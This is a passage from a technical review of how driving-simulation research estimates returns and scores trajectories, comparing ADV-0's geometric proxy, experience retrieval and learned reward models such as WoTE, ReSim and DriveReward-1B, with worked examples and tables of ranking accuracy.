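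One could instead predict the ego's reaction with a network that takes the other vehicle's path as input. Zhang and colleagues decided against this because such networks learn from human drivers, and a policy in training doesn't drive like them. They did test an attack generator based on M2I, a predictor of this kind. It caused collisions with the trained policy in 19% of scenes, barely more than the 14% without any attack.

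### The missing speed term

The proxy leaves out the speed term in the simulator's reward, $0.1\,v_t$ per step. Whether that matters depends on the unit of speed. The paper doesn't state the unit, and its code isn't public.

Suppose the ego stalls after 12 meters with one candidate and crashes after 20 meters with another. Under the proxy's formula, the stall scores 12 and the crash scores 20 − 10 = 10, so the crash is the harder scene. If speed is in meters per second, the speed term doubles the reward for distance. The returns are then 24 for the stall and 40 − 10 = 30 for the crash, so the stall is harder.

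According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the standard environment also has a speed term with a factor of 0.1, but it first divides the speed by a maximum of 80 km/h. The environment for recorded scenes has no speed term by default, so ADV-0 must have added one, possibly by copying the standard version.

| Speed term | Stall after 12 m | Crash after 20 m | Harder for the ego |
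|---|---|---|---|
| None (the proxy) | 12 | 10 | Crash |
| Share of 80 km/h | 12.5 | 10.9 | Crash |
| Meters per second | 24 | 30 | Stall |
| Kilometers per hour | 55 | 82 | Stall |

The published results are weak evidence of which unit of speed the return uses. In recorded traffic, policies trained with ADV-0 complete 74% of the route on average and have an average return of 49.6. Bonuses and penalties could shift that return by up to 10 points either way. Ignoring them, the average route would be about 15 meters long if speed is in kilometers per hour, 33 meters if it is in meters per second, and 64 meters if it is a share of 80 km/h. Human drivers covered these routes in about nine seconds. Covering 15 meters in that time would be walking pace, so kilometers per hour seems unlikely. Covering 64 meters would mean driving at about 26 km/h, which sounds like city traffic, but 33 meters is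 also possible if many of the scenes involve waiting at junctions.

Even if speed is in meters per second, omitting the speed term probably does limited damage to the preference labels. With a single stored drive, the omission can't change the proxy's order, because earlier contact means a lower return with or without the term. It matters when the estimate averages several drives, or when the simulator's outcomes differ from the stored ones, as in the example. The two proxy scores in that example are only 2 points apart, and ADV-0 discards pairs within 5 points of each other. This rule removes every such reversal between a stall and a crash. The order flips only if the ego gets between 5 and 10 meters further before the crash than before the stall, and the proxy scores are then always less than 5 points apart. ADV-0 doesn't apply the rule when it chooses which candidate the ego will face,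 so the error could still affect that choice.

### Looking up a similar past drive

Experience retrieval avoids both problems because a recorded return already includes the ego's reactions and every term of the reward. The ADV-0 paper describes a method that searches the ego's replay buffer, a store of past driving used for training. If the buffer contains the same scene, the method uses its recorded return. Otherwise, it uses the return of the scene with the most similar trajectories.

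Taken literally, this can't produce preference labels, because all 32 candidates belong to the same scene and would get the same recorded return. The published results rule out this reading, since retrieval picks the oracle's first choice much more often than the 1 in 32 expected by chance. The lookup must therefore depend on the candidate, most likely by comparing its path with the paths that other vehicles took in recorded episodes.

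On that reading, retrieval in the street scene would give each candidate the return of the most similar stored episode. Suppose the buffer holds three episodes: one in which the van cut in and braked (return 12), one in which it merged late (39) and one in which it stayed in its lane (50). Candidate B, in which the van cuts in but keeps rolling, is closest to the first, so its estimate is 12, but its true return is 30. The two paths are similar, but the small difference between them lets the ego avoid the crash in B. Returns can jump when a path shifts by half a meter or half a second, and a lookup based on similarity is least reliable near such jumps.

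Ties are another difficulty. If a scene has five recorded episodes, its 32 candidates can get at most five different estimates, so at least 87 of the 496 pairs will tie. A larger buffer has more distinct values, but many of them come from older policies or other scenes.

Several details that would affect the result are missing from the paper:

- It doesn't define similarity. The comparison could cover the other vehicle's path, the ego's or both, and it could ignore the road layout or include it.
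- It doesn't explain how to compare trajectories from different maps, although it rejects a shared buffer for the geometric proxy for exactly this reason.
- If the same scene has several recorded returns, the estimate could be the latest, the average or the lowest.
- PPO discards its data after each update and has no replay buffer, so it is unclear where the recorded returns come from when the ego trains with it.

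Estimating values from similar past experience is an older idea in reinforcement learning, called episodic control. *Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control* (2021) traces it to 2007 work by Lengyel and Dayan, in which an agent repeats stored sequences of actions. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual version, in which a table holds the highest return that followed each action in each state. If an action and state aren't in the table together, the estimate is the average over the most similar entries.

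*Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) keeps a separate buffer for each action and searches it for the states closest to the current one. This avoids the problem of identical estimates, because two actions in the same state draw on different records. In driving, the candidate trajectory corresponds to the action. Trajectories vary continuously, so there can't be a buffer for each one, and the similarity measure has to distinguish between them instead.

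Episodic control also typically averages over several neighbors. A later version, Neural Episodic Control, uses up to 50 and measures similarity with a learned representation of the state. ADV-0's retrieval uses only one neighbor, so its estimate has all the randomness of a single past episode. Averaging would reduce that noise but mix in less similar drives.

The method works best where the same action reliably leads to the same result. *Model-Free Episodic Control* recommends it for settings with little noise, and *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) adds that table-based versions generalize poorly to new situations. Adversarial training presents both problems, because the policy acts partly at random and keeps changing, and the generator keeps producing new paths. The ADV-0 paper's retrieval results apply to a simple version of the method, and a learned representation or more neighbors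 might improve the estimates.

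## How are reward models for driving trajectories built?

A reward model is a neural network that learns from many scored drives how paths relate to results. The scores usually come from a simulator. In principle, the model can handle cases where the ego vehicle reacts, which the geometric proxy gets wrong, and cases where two similar paths lead to different outcomes, which retrieval gets wrong.

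### Predicting the return directly

The ADV-0 paper tests the simplest design as an alternative to its geometric proxy. A network takes the scene, the ego's path and the other vehicle's path, and predicts the return as a single number. It trains on past interactions whose returns the simulator has already recorded, so training needs no extra rollouts. In the street scene, such a network could learn that the ego usually stops in time when the van keeps rolling (candidate B) but not when the van brakes (candidate A). The recorded returns also include the speed term, which the proxy leaves out.

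The ego's path is an awkward input. When the network scores a new candidate, the ego hasn't driven against it yet, so the path presumably has to come from an earlier drive. If the training examples use the path the ego drove in each episode, that path already reflects its reaction to the van, and a path that ends after 22 meters almost reveals that it crashed. The network could then predict most returns correctly from the ego's path alone and learn little about the van's path, which is the only input that differs between the 32 candidates in a scene.

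The training set is also small. A full training run yields only about 11,000 returns, many of them from older versions of the policy. In the paper's comparison, the network ranks candidates somewhat less accurately than the proxy.

The paper suggests that future work could use the Q-network that some reinforcement learning algorithms already train to predict the return from the current state and the ego's next action. This network would adapt to changes in the policy better than a separate one. But the ego's sensor readings at the start of a scene don't depend on what the van is about to do, so an ordinary Q-network would give all 32 candidates the same value. It would need the candidate path as an extra input.

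### Predicting the future before scoring it

Most reward models for driving score the ego's own plans, and they work from camera images instead of exact positions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model*, built a planner called WoTE that predicts what each plan would lead to and scores the prediction. It works in four steps:

1. A network converts camera images and laser scans into a bird's-eye-view grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the surroundings from above.
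2. The planner takes 256 stock trajectories and adjusts each one to the scene.
3. For each trajectory, a world model (a network that predicts how a situation will develop) computes the grid two seconds ahead, and from that the grid four seconds ahead.
4. A reward model takes the present and predicted grids and outputs six numbers: the five PDMS subscores and a measure of similarity to human driving.

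The car then follows the trajectory with the best combined score.

A recording contains only one future, but step 3 needs one for every trajectory. Li and colleagues use a simulator to generate the missing futures, which gives them a map of the scene and the subscores for each trajectory. With about 103,000 training scenes, they get roughly 26 million scored trajectories. They can compute all the scores in advance because PDMS doesn't depend on the policy.

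The predicted futures seem to help. In a shortened training run, the planner averaged a PDMS of 81.0 without scoring alternatives. Choosing between trajectories using the present grid raised this to 83.2, and adding the predicted grids raised it to 85.6. Predicting four seconds ahead in a single step gave only 84.0. The whole process takes 18.7 milliseconds for 256 trajectories.

The grid is coarse, however. Li and colleagues give 8 by 8 cells as a typical size, and if these cover the same 64-meter square as the laser scan, each cell is 8 meters wide. The numbers in a cell can encode finer detail, but using them to tell whether two cars will pass half a meter apart must be harder than using the simulator's exact rectangles.

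In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) use nine recent front-camera frames and a planned trajectory to generate a video of the car's view over the next four seconds. A separate network, Video2Reward, scores the video. They train it on clips from CARLA, a simulator with rendered images, to predict CARLA's infraction score, which falls when the car collides, runs a red light, leaves the road or drives too slowly. They then apply it to generated videos of real streets. This relies on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, to extract features that mean the same thing in rendered and real scenes.

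Yang and colleagues tested the scores on 250 pairs of trajectories, each pairing the expert's trajectory with one from a randomly chosen different scene. ReSim gave the expert's trajectory the higher score more often than the competing reward models did, in both CARLA and NAVSIM. This is a fairly easy test, since a left turn from another scene will usually end on the sidewalk if the road is straight. Some of the labels are also wrong, because a random trajectory can happen to suit the scene.

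In a second, more informative test, Yang and colleagues picked 300 NAVSIM scenes in which only one of two planners succeeded, and had the reward model choose between the two plans.

| Choice of plan | Average PDMS |
|---|---|
| Always the first planner | 47.7 |
| Always the second planner | 47.2 |
| Reward from Vista, an earlier video model | 59.2 |
| ReSim, generator trained without CARLA data | 69.7 |
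| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better plan | 94.2 |

The averages for the two planners add up to 94.9 and the better plan averages 94.2, so the worse plan must average 0.7. If mistakes are equally likely in all scenes, ReSim's score of 74.1 corresponds to choosing correctly in about 79% of them, compared with 63% for Vista. ReSim therefore chooses the failed plan about one time in five, even though the two plans differ in PDMS by an average of 93.5 points out of 100.

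ReSim is also slow, taking two minutes to generate a four-second video on an A100 graphics card. One ADV-0 adversary update requires 5,120 scores, and generating that many videos would take a week on one card, compared with about two hours of simulation at CAT's training speed. Errors in the video can also affect the score. Yang and colleagues show a failure in which the car drives through a parapet, and a reward model might well score that as safe driving.

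### Scoring a plan without predicting the future

Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *IRL-VLA*, score trajectories without predicting the future. They wanted to train a camera-based planner with reinforcement learning, but rendering new images for every plan is slow. Their reward model converts the camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid, collects the features at the points the trajectory passes through, and sends them to eight small networks. Each network predicts one subscore of EPDMS. The model omits one EPDMS comfort measure because it would require two simulations per scene.

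Jiang and colleagues train the network to reproduce scores computed by the NAVSIM simulator. They call this inverse reinforcement learning, although the term usually means inferring goals from someone's behavior. The loss depends on the type of subscore: binary cross-entropy for those that are 0 or 1, three-class cross-entropy for those that can also be 0.5, and squared error for progress.

Jiang and colleagues' formula for the total reward is a weighted sum, whereas EPDMS multiplies the safety terms. If the implementation follows the formula, a plan that hits another car loses its points for collisions and probably for time to collision, but can keep its points for the other six subscores. The reward could then rank plans differently from EPDMS even if every predicted subscore were correct. They evaluate the planner trained with this reward but don't report how well the reward model matches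 the simulator.

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built DriveReward-1B, which has about a billion parameters, from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Its input is a front-camera image and text containing the navigation instruction, the car's speed and acceleration, and the trajectory's coordinates. It writes an explanation of what the trajectory would do, followed by seven scores. Five are the PDMS subscores. The other two cover command following (whether the trajectory follows the navigation instruction) and legality (whether it runs a red light or crosses a solid line).

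The explanation matters more than any other part of the design. Without it, accuracy on collisions falls from 80.6% to 71.3%. Accuracy falls by only 0.1 points without the first stage of training, on 800,000 questions and answers about driving, and by 1.5 points without a module that teaches the model three-dimensional geometry.

### Adding failures to the data

Human drivers rarely crash, so a model trained only on recorded drives could predict "no collision" every time and almost always be right. It would be useless for ranking. Each of these projects therefore adds bad trajectories:

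- WoTE's stock trajectories are the same in every scene, so many of them are bound to lead off the road or into another vehicle.
- Jiang and colleagues use a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory. They keep the unfinished trajectories from every step, add between 32 and 8,192 stock trajectories, and start the car from several positions in each scene.
- Yang and colleagues recorded 88,000 clips in CARLA, about half of them hazardous. An expert program drives for one second, and then another program swerves, forces a lane change or accelerates into the car ahead.
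- DriveReward combines the human's own trajectory with trajectories retrieved from other drives with a similar vehicle state, and with plans from existing planners.

ReSim provides some direct evidence that including CARLA clips in the generator's training helps. Removing them lowered the average PDMS in the selection test from 74.1 to 69.7, which corresponds to a drop from about 79% to 74% correct choices.

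The type of failure probably matters as well as the number. A swerve at full throttle is easy to recognize, but a planner's own mistakes tend to be subtler, such as braking half a second late. A reward model trained mainly on swerves may therefore rank two ordinary-looking plans poorly, which is a good reason to include real planners' output, as DriveReward does. ADV-0's network has less of this problem because its attacks cause many crashes by the policy being trained.

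### How accurate is DriveReward-1B?

Chen and colleagues tested their model on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test set. The fine-tuned baseline in the table is their starting model after fine-tuning on their dataset.

| Measure | Qwen3.5 (4B), no driving training | Fine-tuned baseline (1B) | DriveReward-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on collisions | 59.9% | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy on drivable area | 61.5% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
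| Accuracy on command following | 80.1% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on legality | 78.8% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Mean error in progress | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

General-purpose models estimate progress poorly. Qwen's average error is above 0.5, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time, since progress lies between 0 and 1.

DriveReward-1B's two highest figures, for legality and command following, are less impressive than they look. Most trajectories in the training data are legal, and if the same is true of the test set, a model could get a high legality score by labeling every trajectory legal. Command following covers only broad maneuvers such as turning left or going straight, which the model can probably judge by comparing the trajectory's coordinates with the instruction, without using the image.

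The collision figure is the most relevant to preference labels. Suppose one plan in a pair causes a collision and the other doesn't, and the model classifies each correctly 80.6% of the time, independently. It would then classify both correctly in 65% of such pairs and both incorrectly in 4%. In the remaining 31%, it would give both plans the same collision score, so their order would depend on the other subscores. In practice the errors won't be independent, because both plans come from the same image. If the model misses a parked truck, it may score both plans as collision-free.

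### Regression and pairwise losses

A reward model can learn to predict scores or to predict which of two candidates is better. Let $f(x,a)$ be the network's output for candidate $a$ in scene $x$, and $J(x,a)$ the true score. With higher scores better, and $a$ preferred to $b$, the two standard losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big(f(x,a) - J(x,a)\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(f(x,a) - f(x,b)\big).$$

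The first is regression. The second is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the network's outputs as the scores.

Regression can achieve a small average error without learning to rank. Suppose the average return per scene has a standard deviation of 15 points across scenes, and the returns of candidates within a scene have a standard deviation of 5. The total variance is 225 + 25 = 250. A network that predicts only the scene's average explains 90% of this variance but gives every candidate in the scene the same score. Preference pairs depend only on the other 10%. In the pairwise loss, anything the two candidates have in common cancels, so predicting the scene's average does not reduce the loss.

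Even a network that distinguishes between candidates can misorder those with similar returns. Suppose its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is small compared with the range of 12 to 50 in the street scene. It then reverses A and B, which are 18 points apart, about 0.5% of the time, and B and C, which are 4 points apart, 29% of the time. An error that affects both candidates equally doesn't change their order, so the average error alone doesn't determine how many pairs are wrong.

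Predicting subscores leads to a related problem. Take two safe plans with full marks for comfort and time to collision, one with a progress score of 0.9 and the other 0.8. Their PDMS values are 0.958 and 0.917. Now suppose the network gives the first plan a 93% chance of avoiding a collision and the second 99%. Both predictions are close to the truth, but multiplying by them gives 0.891 and 0.908, which reverses the order. WoTE's formula gives the logarithm of the collision term a weight of 0.5, which amounts to taking the square root of the probability. That gives 0.924 and 0.912, so the order survives. (The KTO experiments described earlier use the same weights.)

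DriveReward-1B has difficulty with close comparisons of this kind. Chen and colleagues had an existing planner produce four plans per scene and used the model to pick one. The planner's average PDMS was 90.3, and always picking the best of the four would have given 93.0. The model's picks averaged 90.5, a gain of 0.2 points out of a possible 2.7. The plans it picked made more progress than the planner's usual plans, but collided and left the road slightly more often.

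The pairwise loss also has drawbacks. Its gradient is largest on pairs that the network orders wrongly or can't separate. Many of these are near-ties, where a label from a single noisy rollout is least reliable. A margin like ADV-0's can remove the near-ties. Scores trained with this loss also have no fixed scale, so they can't be compared with a threshold, as KTO requires, or with a margin measured in points.

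Chen and colleagues have a different objection to training on preferences alone. Driving has explicit metrics, and a preference doesn't show which of them a trajectory violated. That information is useful for diagnosing a planner or reweighting the subscores, but it matters less for DPO, which uses only the order. WoTE combines both approaches by predicting each simulator subscore separately and training the similarity score with a loss that compares all the trajectories in a scene.

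The choice also depends on the available data. NAVSIM can score thousands of trajectories in the same scene on equal terms, which suits making pairs. ADV-0 has about 28 past episodes per scene, spread over the whole of training. If the ego scored 12 against one candidate early in training and 45 against another much later, the difference may be due to the ego's improvement rather than the candidates. A pairwise loss would still train the model to rank the first candidate as harder.

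### Outdated policies and missing inputs

ADV-0's network learns from returns that become outdated as the ego's policy improves. Retraining on recent episodes helps but leaves fewer examples. One could also give the network a description of the current policy, such as its latest drives through the scene.

Models that predict PDMS don't have outdated labels, but the planner may start to propose trajectories unlike those in the training data. Li and colleagues tested a mild version of this by giving WoTE 1,024 stock trajectories instead of the 256 it had trained on. Without the step that adjusts trajectories to the scene, average PDMS rose from 84.0 to 85.3, so the reward model worked well on the new ones. But the new trajectories also came from clustering human drives, and a planner in training could propose trajectories much less like the original data.

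Some errors would remain even with unlimited training data, because the simulator uses information that the network doesn't receive. To compute PDMS, NAVSIM uses the position of every labeled object and its recorded path over the next four seconds. DriveReward-1B receives a view from the front camera, which doesn't show a car coming up from behind in the next lane, so it can't reliably judge a lane change. ADV-0's network has an advantage because it receives the van's entire future path, and the main unknown is the ego's response.

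Disagreement with the simulator for this reason is sometimes desirable. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the curb and stays there throughout the recording. PDMS gives the higher score to a plan that drives past at full speed, because it makes more progress and the pedestrian never steps out. A network without access to the future may score slowing down higher, because it has learned that some pedestrians in that position do step out. That counts as an error when the network is compared with the simulator, but it may be the better label for training a careful driver.

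### Judging what the rules leave out

Computing PDMS for a scene requires labels for the vehicles and pedestrians and a map of the drivable area. A learned reward model needs these only for its training data. Once trained, it can score plans for ordinary camera footage, which is far more plentiful. It can also run in a moving car, as WoTE does, where the recorded future that PDMS relies on doesn't exist yet.

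A learned model can also cover behavior that PDMS ignores. Chen and colleagues give the example of a fork where the route requires the car to merge right. A plan that continues safely straight ahead gets a high PDMS even though it takes the wrong road. PDMS also ignores traffic lights. EPDMS has a term for them, but that term depends on labels for the lights, whereas a vision-language model can check the image for a red light.

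The reliability of these extra judgments depends on their labels. DriveReward's command-following label comes from a simple rule that checks whether the plan ends close enough laterally to the human's path. The learned version is useful mainly where there is no human path to compare with, but there only the navigation instruction indicates the intended route, and an instruction such as "turn left" is too coarse to specify a highway exit. The legality labels come from a larger vision-language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was given the front-camera image with the planned trajectory drawn on it. The 97.6% accuracy on legality therefore measures agreement with Qwen, and DriveReward-1B may have learned Qwen's mistakes about traffic lights.

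## How closely does each substitute reproduce the simulator's ranking?

The ADV-0 paper tests four substitutes for the simulator on the same candidates. Each ranking covers 32 candidates in one of 20 scenes that the ego hasn't trained on. The test is repeated for five training runs, each after 250,000, 500,000, 750,000 and 1 million steps, which gives 400 rankings from 12,800 oracle rollouts.

### ADV-0's comparison

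| Estimator | Spearman correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 agreement | Recall in top four | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 15.6 |
| Replay-only | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 5.7 ± 0.8 |
| Experience retrieval | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 4.4 ± 0.7 |
| Reward model | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |
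| Geometric proxy | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oracle rollout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs. The values for a random order follow from the number of candidates, except for the regret, which comes from the returns in the next table.

The estimators rank in the same order on all five measures. The proxy ranks the hardest candidate first in 61% of the rankings and second, third or fourth in another 23%, so when its first choice is wrong, the hardest candidate is usually among its next three.

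The paper names replay-only scoring but doesn't describe it. It presumably compares each candidate with a single drive through recorded traffic, with no attacks on the ego. If so, much of the proxy's advantage over it (0.77 against 0.56) probably comes from using up to five recent drives, some of which include the ego's reactions to earlier attacks.

The proxy's lead over the reward model is smaller but probably not due to chance in the training runs. If the runs are independent, the lead is 2 to 3.5 times its standard error, depending on the measure. But the test covers only 20 scenes, and the spread across runs doesn't show how much the results would change with a different set of scenes.

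### Why more crashes can do less damage

The paper also reports what happens when the ego faces the candidate that each method selects.

| Selection method | True return | Crashes | Failures without a collision | Realism penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2 ± 1.4 | 31% | 7% | 9.8 |
| Collision-only | 34.6 ± 1.8 | 57% | 8% | 12.0 |
| Geometric proxy | 29.9 ± 1.7 | 51% | 21% | 11.4 |
| Oracle | 27.6 ± 1.6 | 54% | 23% | 11.5 |

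Compared with a random choice, the proxy's choice lowers the ego's return by 43.2 − 29.9 = 13.3 points, and the oracle's choice lowers it by 15.6. The proxy therefore recovers about 85% (13.3/15.6) of the gap between random and oracle selection. The same calculation with the regrets in the first table gives 78% for the reward model, 72% for retrieval and 63% for replay-only scoring. Collision-only selection recovers 55%.

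The 85% could be somewhat too high or too low. The paper labels its random choices "random prior", which may mean that they come from the original generator and not from the one that training has made more aggressive. If so, a random pick from the tested candidates would give a lower return than the paper's random choices. If that return were 40, for example, the proxy's share would be 81%. The share would instead be higher than 85% if the ego acted partly at random, because the lowest of 32 noisy results is usually lower than the same candidate's average, and even a perfect estimator would then be unlikely to match the oracle's 27.6.

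Collision-only selection causes more crashes than the oracle's choices, yet it leaves the ego with 7 more points. The main difference is in episodes that fail without a collision, for instance because the ego stalls or strays from its path. These are nearly three times as common with the proxy and the oracle.

The table allows a rough estimate of what each kind of failure costs. Suppose that episodes with the same kind of outcome have the same average return, whichever method selected the attack. Let $a$ be the average return without a failure, $b$ the average after a crash and $c$ the average after a failure without a collision. The first three rows give

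$$0.62a + 0.31b + 0.07c = 43.2,$$
$$0.35a + 0.57b + 0.08c = 34.6,$$
$$0.28a + 0.51b + 0.21c = 29.9,$$

and the solution is roughly $a = 56$, $b = 25$ and $c = 6$. These values predict a return of 28.0 for the oracle's choices, close to the 27.6 in the table.

By this estimate, the ego loses about 31 points in a crash and about 50 in a failure without a collision. Without the speed term, an ego that crashes after 35 meters gets 35 − 10 = 25 points, while one that stops behind a blocking van after 6 meters gets 6.

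The proxy finds many of these failures even though it never simulates the ego braking, probably because its score depends on when the paths cross. If the van crosses a stored drive early, the real ego may stop instead of hitting the van, but its return is low either way. A score that counts only collisions gives little or no extra weight to an early block, so it can favor a crash near the end of the route, when the ego has already collected most of its points.

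The harmful attacks are also less realistic than random ones, but the proxy's choices are no worse in this respect than the oracle's.

### How far the result can be trusted

The proxy has a built-in advantage because its formula is the simulator's reward without the speed term. The reward model has to learn from examples that a crash costs 10 points and an arrival earns 10. A sensitivity test in the ADV-0 paper shows how much the formula matters:

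| Version of the geometric proxy | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Collisions only | 0.58 |
| Collisions and progress | 0.69 |
| Full formula | 0.77 |
| Full formula with 10% noise | 0.73 |

With either reduced formula, the proxy would rank candidates less accurately than the reward model (0.71). The proxy might therefore lose its lead if the true reward included something that stored paths can't reproduce. One example is a large penalty for hard braking, because how hard the ego brakes depends on the candidate it faces.

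Other learned estimators may also do better than this reward model. It learns by regression from the relatively few returns that training produces, and the paper doesn't state the network's size, the number of returns used or the training time. A larger network with more simulated examples and a pairwise loss might close a gap of 0.06.

The pairwise accuracy of 0.80 may also be higher or lower than the accuracy of ADV-0's training labels, because the test and training select pairs differently. The test counts pairs whose *true* returns differ by more than 5 points, but training uses pairs whose *estimated* returns differ by more than 5. Suppose the proxy predicts a crash with one candidate and an uneventful drive with another, but the real ego brakes in time and loses only 3 points. ADV-0 trains on this pair, but the test excludes it. Conversely, if the proxy scores two candidates as tied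 but their true returns differ by more than 5 points, the test includes the pair and ADV-0 discards it.

The reported measures also differ from what a joint normal distribution of true and estimated returns would produce. Under that distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.77 would mean that the proxy orders 79% of all pairs correctly, and leaving out the close pairs should raise this considerably. The lowest of 32 normal draws is about two standard deviations below the average, so the 15.6-point gap between random and ideal selection suggests a standard deviation of about 7.5 points within a scene. The proxy should then correctly order nearly 89% of the pairs that are more than 5 points apart, but the reported figure is 80%. The proxy's first choice is better than expected, recovering 85% of the gap between random and ideal selection instead of 78%.

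Ties could explain part of this. The proxy gives the same score to every candidate that never touches a stored path, which makes it worse at ordering the harmless candidates but not at finding the most harmful one. However, the reward model shows the same pattern, and neural networks rarely produce exact ties. The paper may also have calculated the correlation across scenes instead of within them, which could have inflated it. The pairwise accuracy is the safer of the two figures for judging preference labels.

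No other group appears to have replicated the comparison. The current version of the paper is dated November 6, 2026. The code isn't public, so anyone replicating the comparison would have to rebuild the generator and all the estimators from their descriptions. The same team designed the proxy, chose the alternatives and ran the test, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives. A replication is therefore more likely to confirm the large difference between the proxy and replay-only scoring than the small one between the proxy and the reward model.

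### Scoring the ego's own plans

A learned scorer usually replaces the simulator when the candidates are plans for the ego vehicle. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a separate network predicts each candidate's EPDMS subscores. Because the scorer is separate, its ranking can override the planner's, and developers can retrain the scorer without changing the planner.

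In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost when such a scorer chooses the trajectory. Their planner, DriveSTA, proposes 64 trajectories, refines them and selects one with a scorer trained on NAVSIM's simulator scores. Each recorded scene has only one human path, so they bent and stretched that path in thousands of ways, ran the variants through the simulator and kept up to 32 of the best as additional training targets.

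| Training targets for refinement | PDMS of selected plan | PDMS of best candidate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human path only | 93.24 | 96.94 | 3.70 |
| Simulated alternatives, one per proposal | 94.75 | 99.77 | 5.03 |
| Simulated alternatives, up to four per proposal | 94.87 | 99.56 | 4.69 |
| The same, without video and motion history | 93.94 | 99.55 | 5.61 |

In the second row, the best of the 64 candidates averages a nearly perfect 99.77, but the scorer's choice averages 94.75. In a smaller test on 128 scenes, the average refined candidate scored 81.05. If that also holds for the full benchmark, the scorer closes about 73% of the gap between a random choice and the best one.

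Most of the regret comes from moderate mistakes. In 1.89% of scenes, the scorer picks a plan with a PDMS of zero, which means the plan collides or leaves the road. Since the best candidate usually scores close to 100, these scenes account for about 1.9 of the 5 points of regret. The other 3 points come from plans that score above zero but below the best candidate, for example because they make less progress or pass too close to another vehicle.

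Regret also depends on the quality of the candidates. Adding the simulated alternatives raised the best candidate's score by 2.83 points but the score of the plan the scorer selected by only 1.51, so regret rose even though the planner drove better. Low regret can therefore just mean that the candidates are equally mediocre.

The scorer's accuracy also depends on its inputs. The best candidates in the last two rows of the table are almost equally good, but regret is 0.92 points higher without video and motion history. Rao and colleagues also tested hiding only the scorer's video while keeping the candidates fixed, and the PDMS of the selected plan fell by 3.20 points.

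Scorers also do better with the kind of candidate they trained on. Rao and colleagues trained one scorer on the planner's initial proposals and another on the refined trajectories, and tested both on both sets:

| Scorer's training data | Choosing among initial proposals | Choosing among refined trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial proposals | 94.42 | 93.53 |
| Refined trajectories | 93.86 | 94.72 |

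*Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* argues that an improved scorer should benefit every planner that exposes its candidates. The result here qualifies that argument, because even two stages of the same planner produce candidates different enough to reverse the order of the two scorers.

Training specifically for ranking had mixed results. Rao and colleagues added a pairwise loss that gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in simulator scores. The loss lowered the PDMS of the selected plan by 0.34 points when the planner trained on real scenes only, and raised it by 0.26 when they added synthetic scenes. The quality of the best candidate barely changed in either case. They trained each version once and reported its best checkpoint on the test benchmark, so differences of this size could be chance.

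### Near-equal plans at the top of the list

In *DriveSuprim* (AAAI 2026), Yao, Li and colleagues used a scorer to rank 8,192 predefined trajectories in each NAVSIM scene. They then used the simulator's scores to find the best one among the scorer's top 1, 4, 16 and 256.

| Plans taken from the top of the list | PDMS of the best one | Its progress score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9 | 86.5 |
| 4 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
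| 16 | 96.1 | 92.0 |
| 256 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
| Human driver, for comparison | 94.8 | 87.5 |

The scorer is good at picking out a small group of strong trajectories but less good at ranking them within that group. The best of its top 16, which make up 0.2% of the trajectories, outscores the human driver on average, but its top-ranked trajectory scores 2.9 points below the human driver.

Progress accounts for much of the PDMS difference between the top plan and the best of 256. The progress score rises by 10.6 points, which contributes at most 4.4 of the 6.8 points of difference.

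Yao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the training data. Most of the 8,192 trajectories are obviously wrong in any given scene, such as those that turn sharply on a straight road. These easy cases dominate the training signal, so the network is trained little on separating sensible plans. The safety labels make this harder because they are mostly yes-or-no, so two almost identical plans can have opposite labels if one barely crosses a threshold.

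To fix this, they add a second network that rescores only the top 256 trajectories. It learns from those candidates alone, so obviously wrong trajectories no longer dominate training. The complete system reaches a PDMS of 93.5, but it also uses artificially rotated scenes and softened labels, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of rescoring.

The potential gain from better ordering is probably smaller than the table suggests. The best of 256 plans scores higher than the first one partly because there are more plans to choose from, which would be true even if the scorer had ordered them randomly. The simulator also uses the recorded future to pick the best plan, and a scorer in a moving car doesn't have that information. The same applies to the 99.77 in Rao and colleagues' study, so no such scorer could reach these values in every scene.

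### When learned scorers beat rules

In the ADV-0 test, a rule-based estimate ranks candidates better than a neural network does. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Improving While Deployed*. They tested several ways of choosing a plan on 15,202 moments of ordinary city driving. Each moment has 133 candidates: 32 plans from a driving model already in use, three randomly altered copies of each plan, and five altered copies of the human driver's path. The altered plans can be far off, because they are stretched or shrunk by a random factor with a standard deviation of 30%. A 60-meter plan might easily end 18 meters early.

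The oracle in this test is the candidate with the smallest average distance from the human driver's path over six seconds.

| Selection method | Picks the closest candidate | Average distance from human path |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.86% | 5.00 m |
| Rule-based | 0.32% | 3.76 m |
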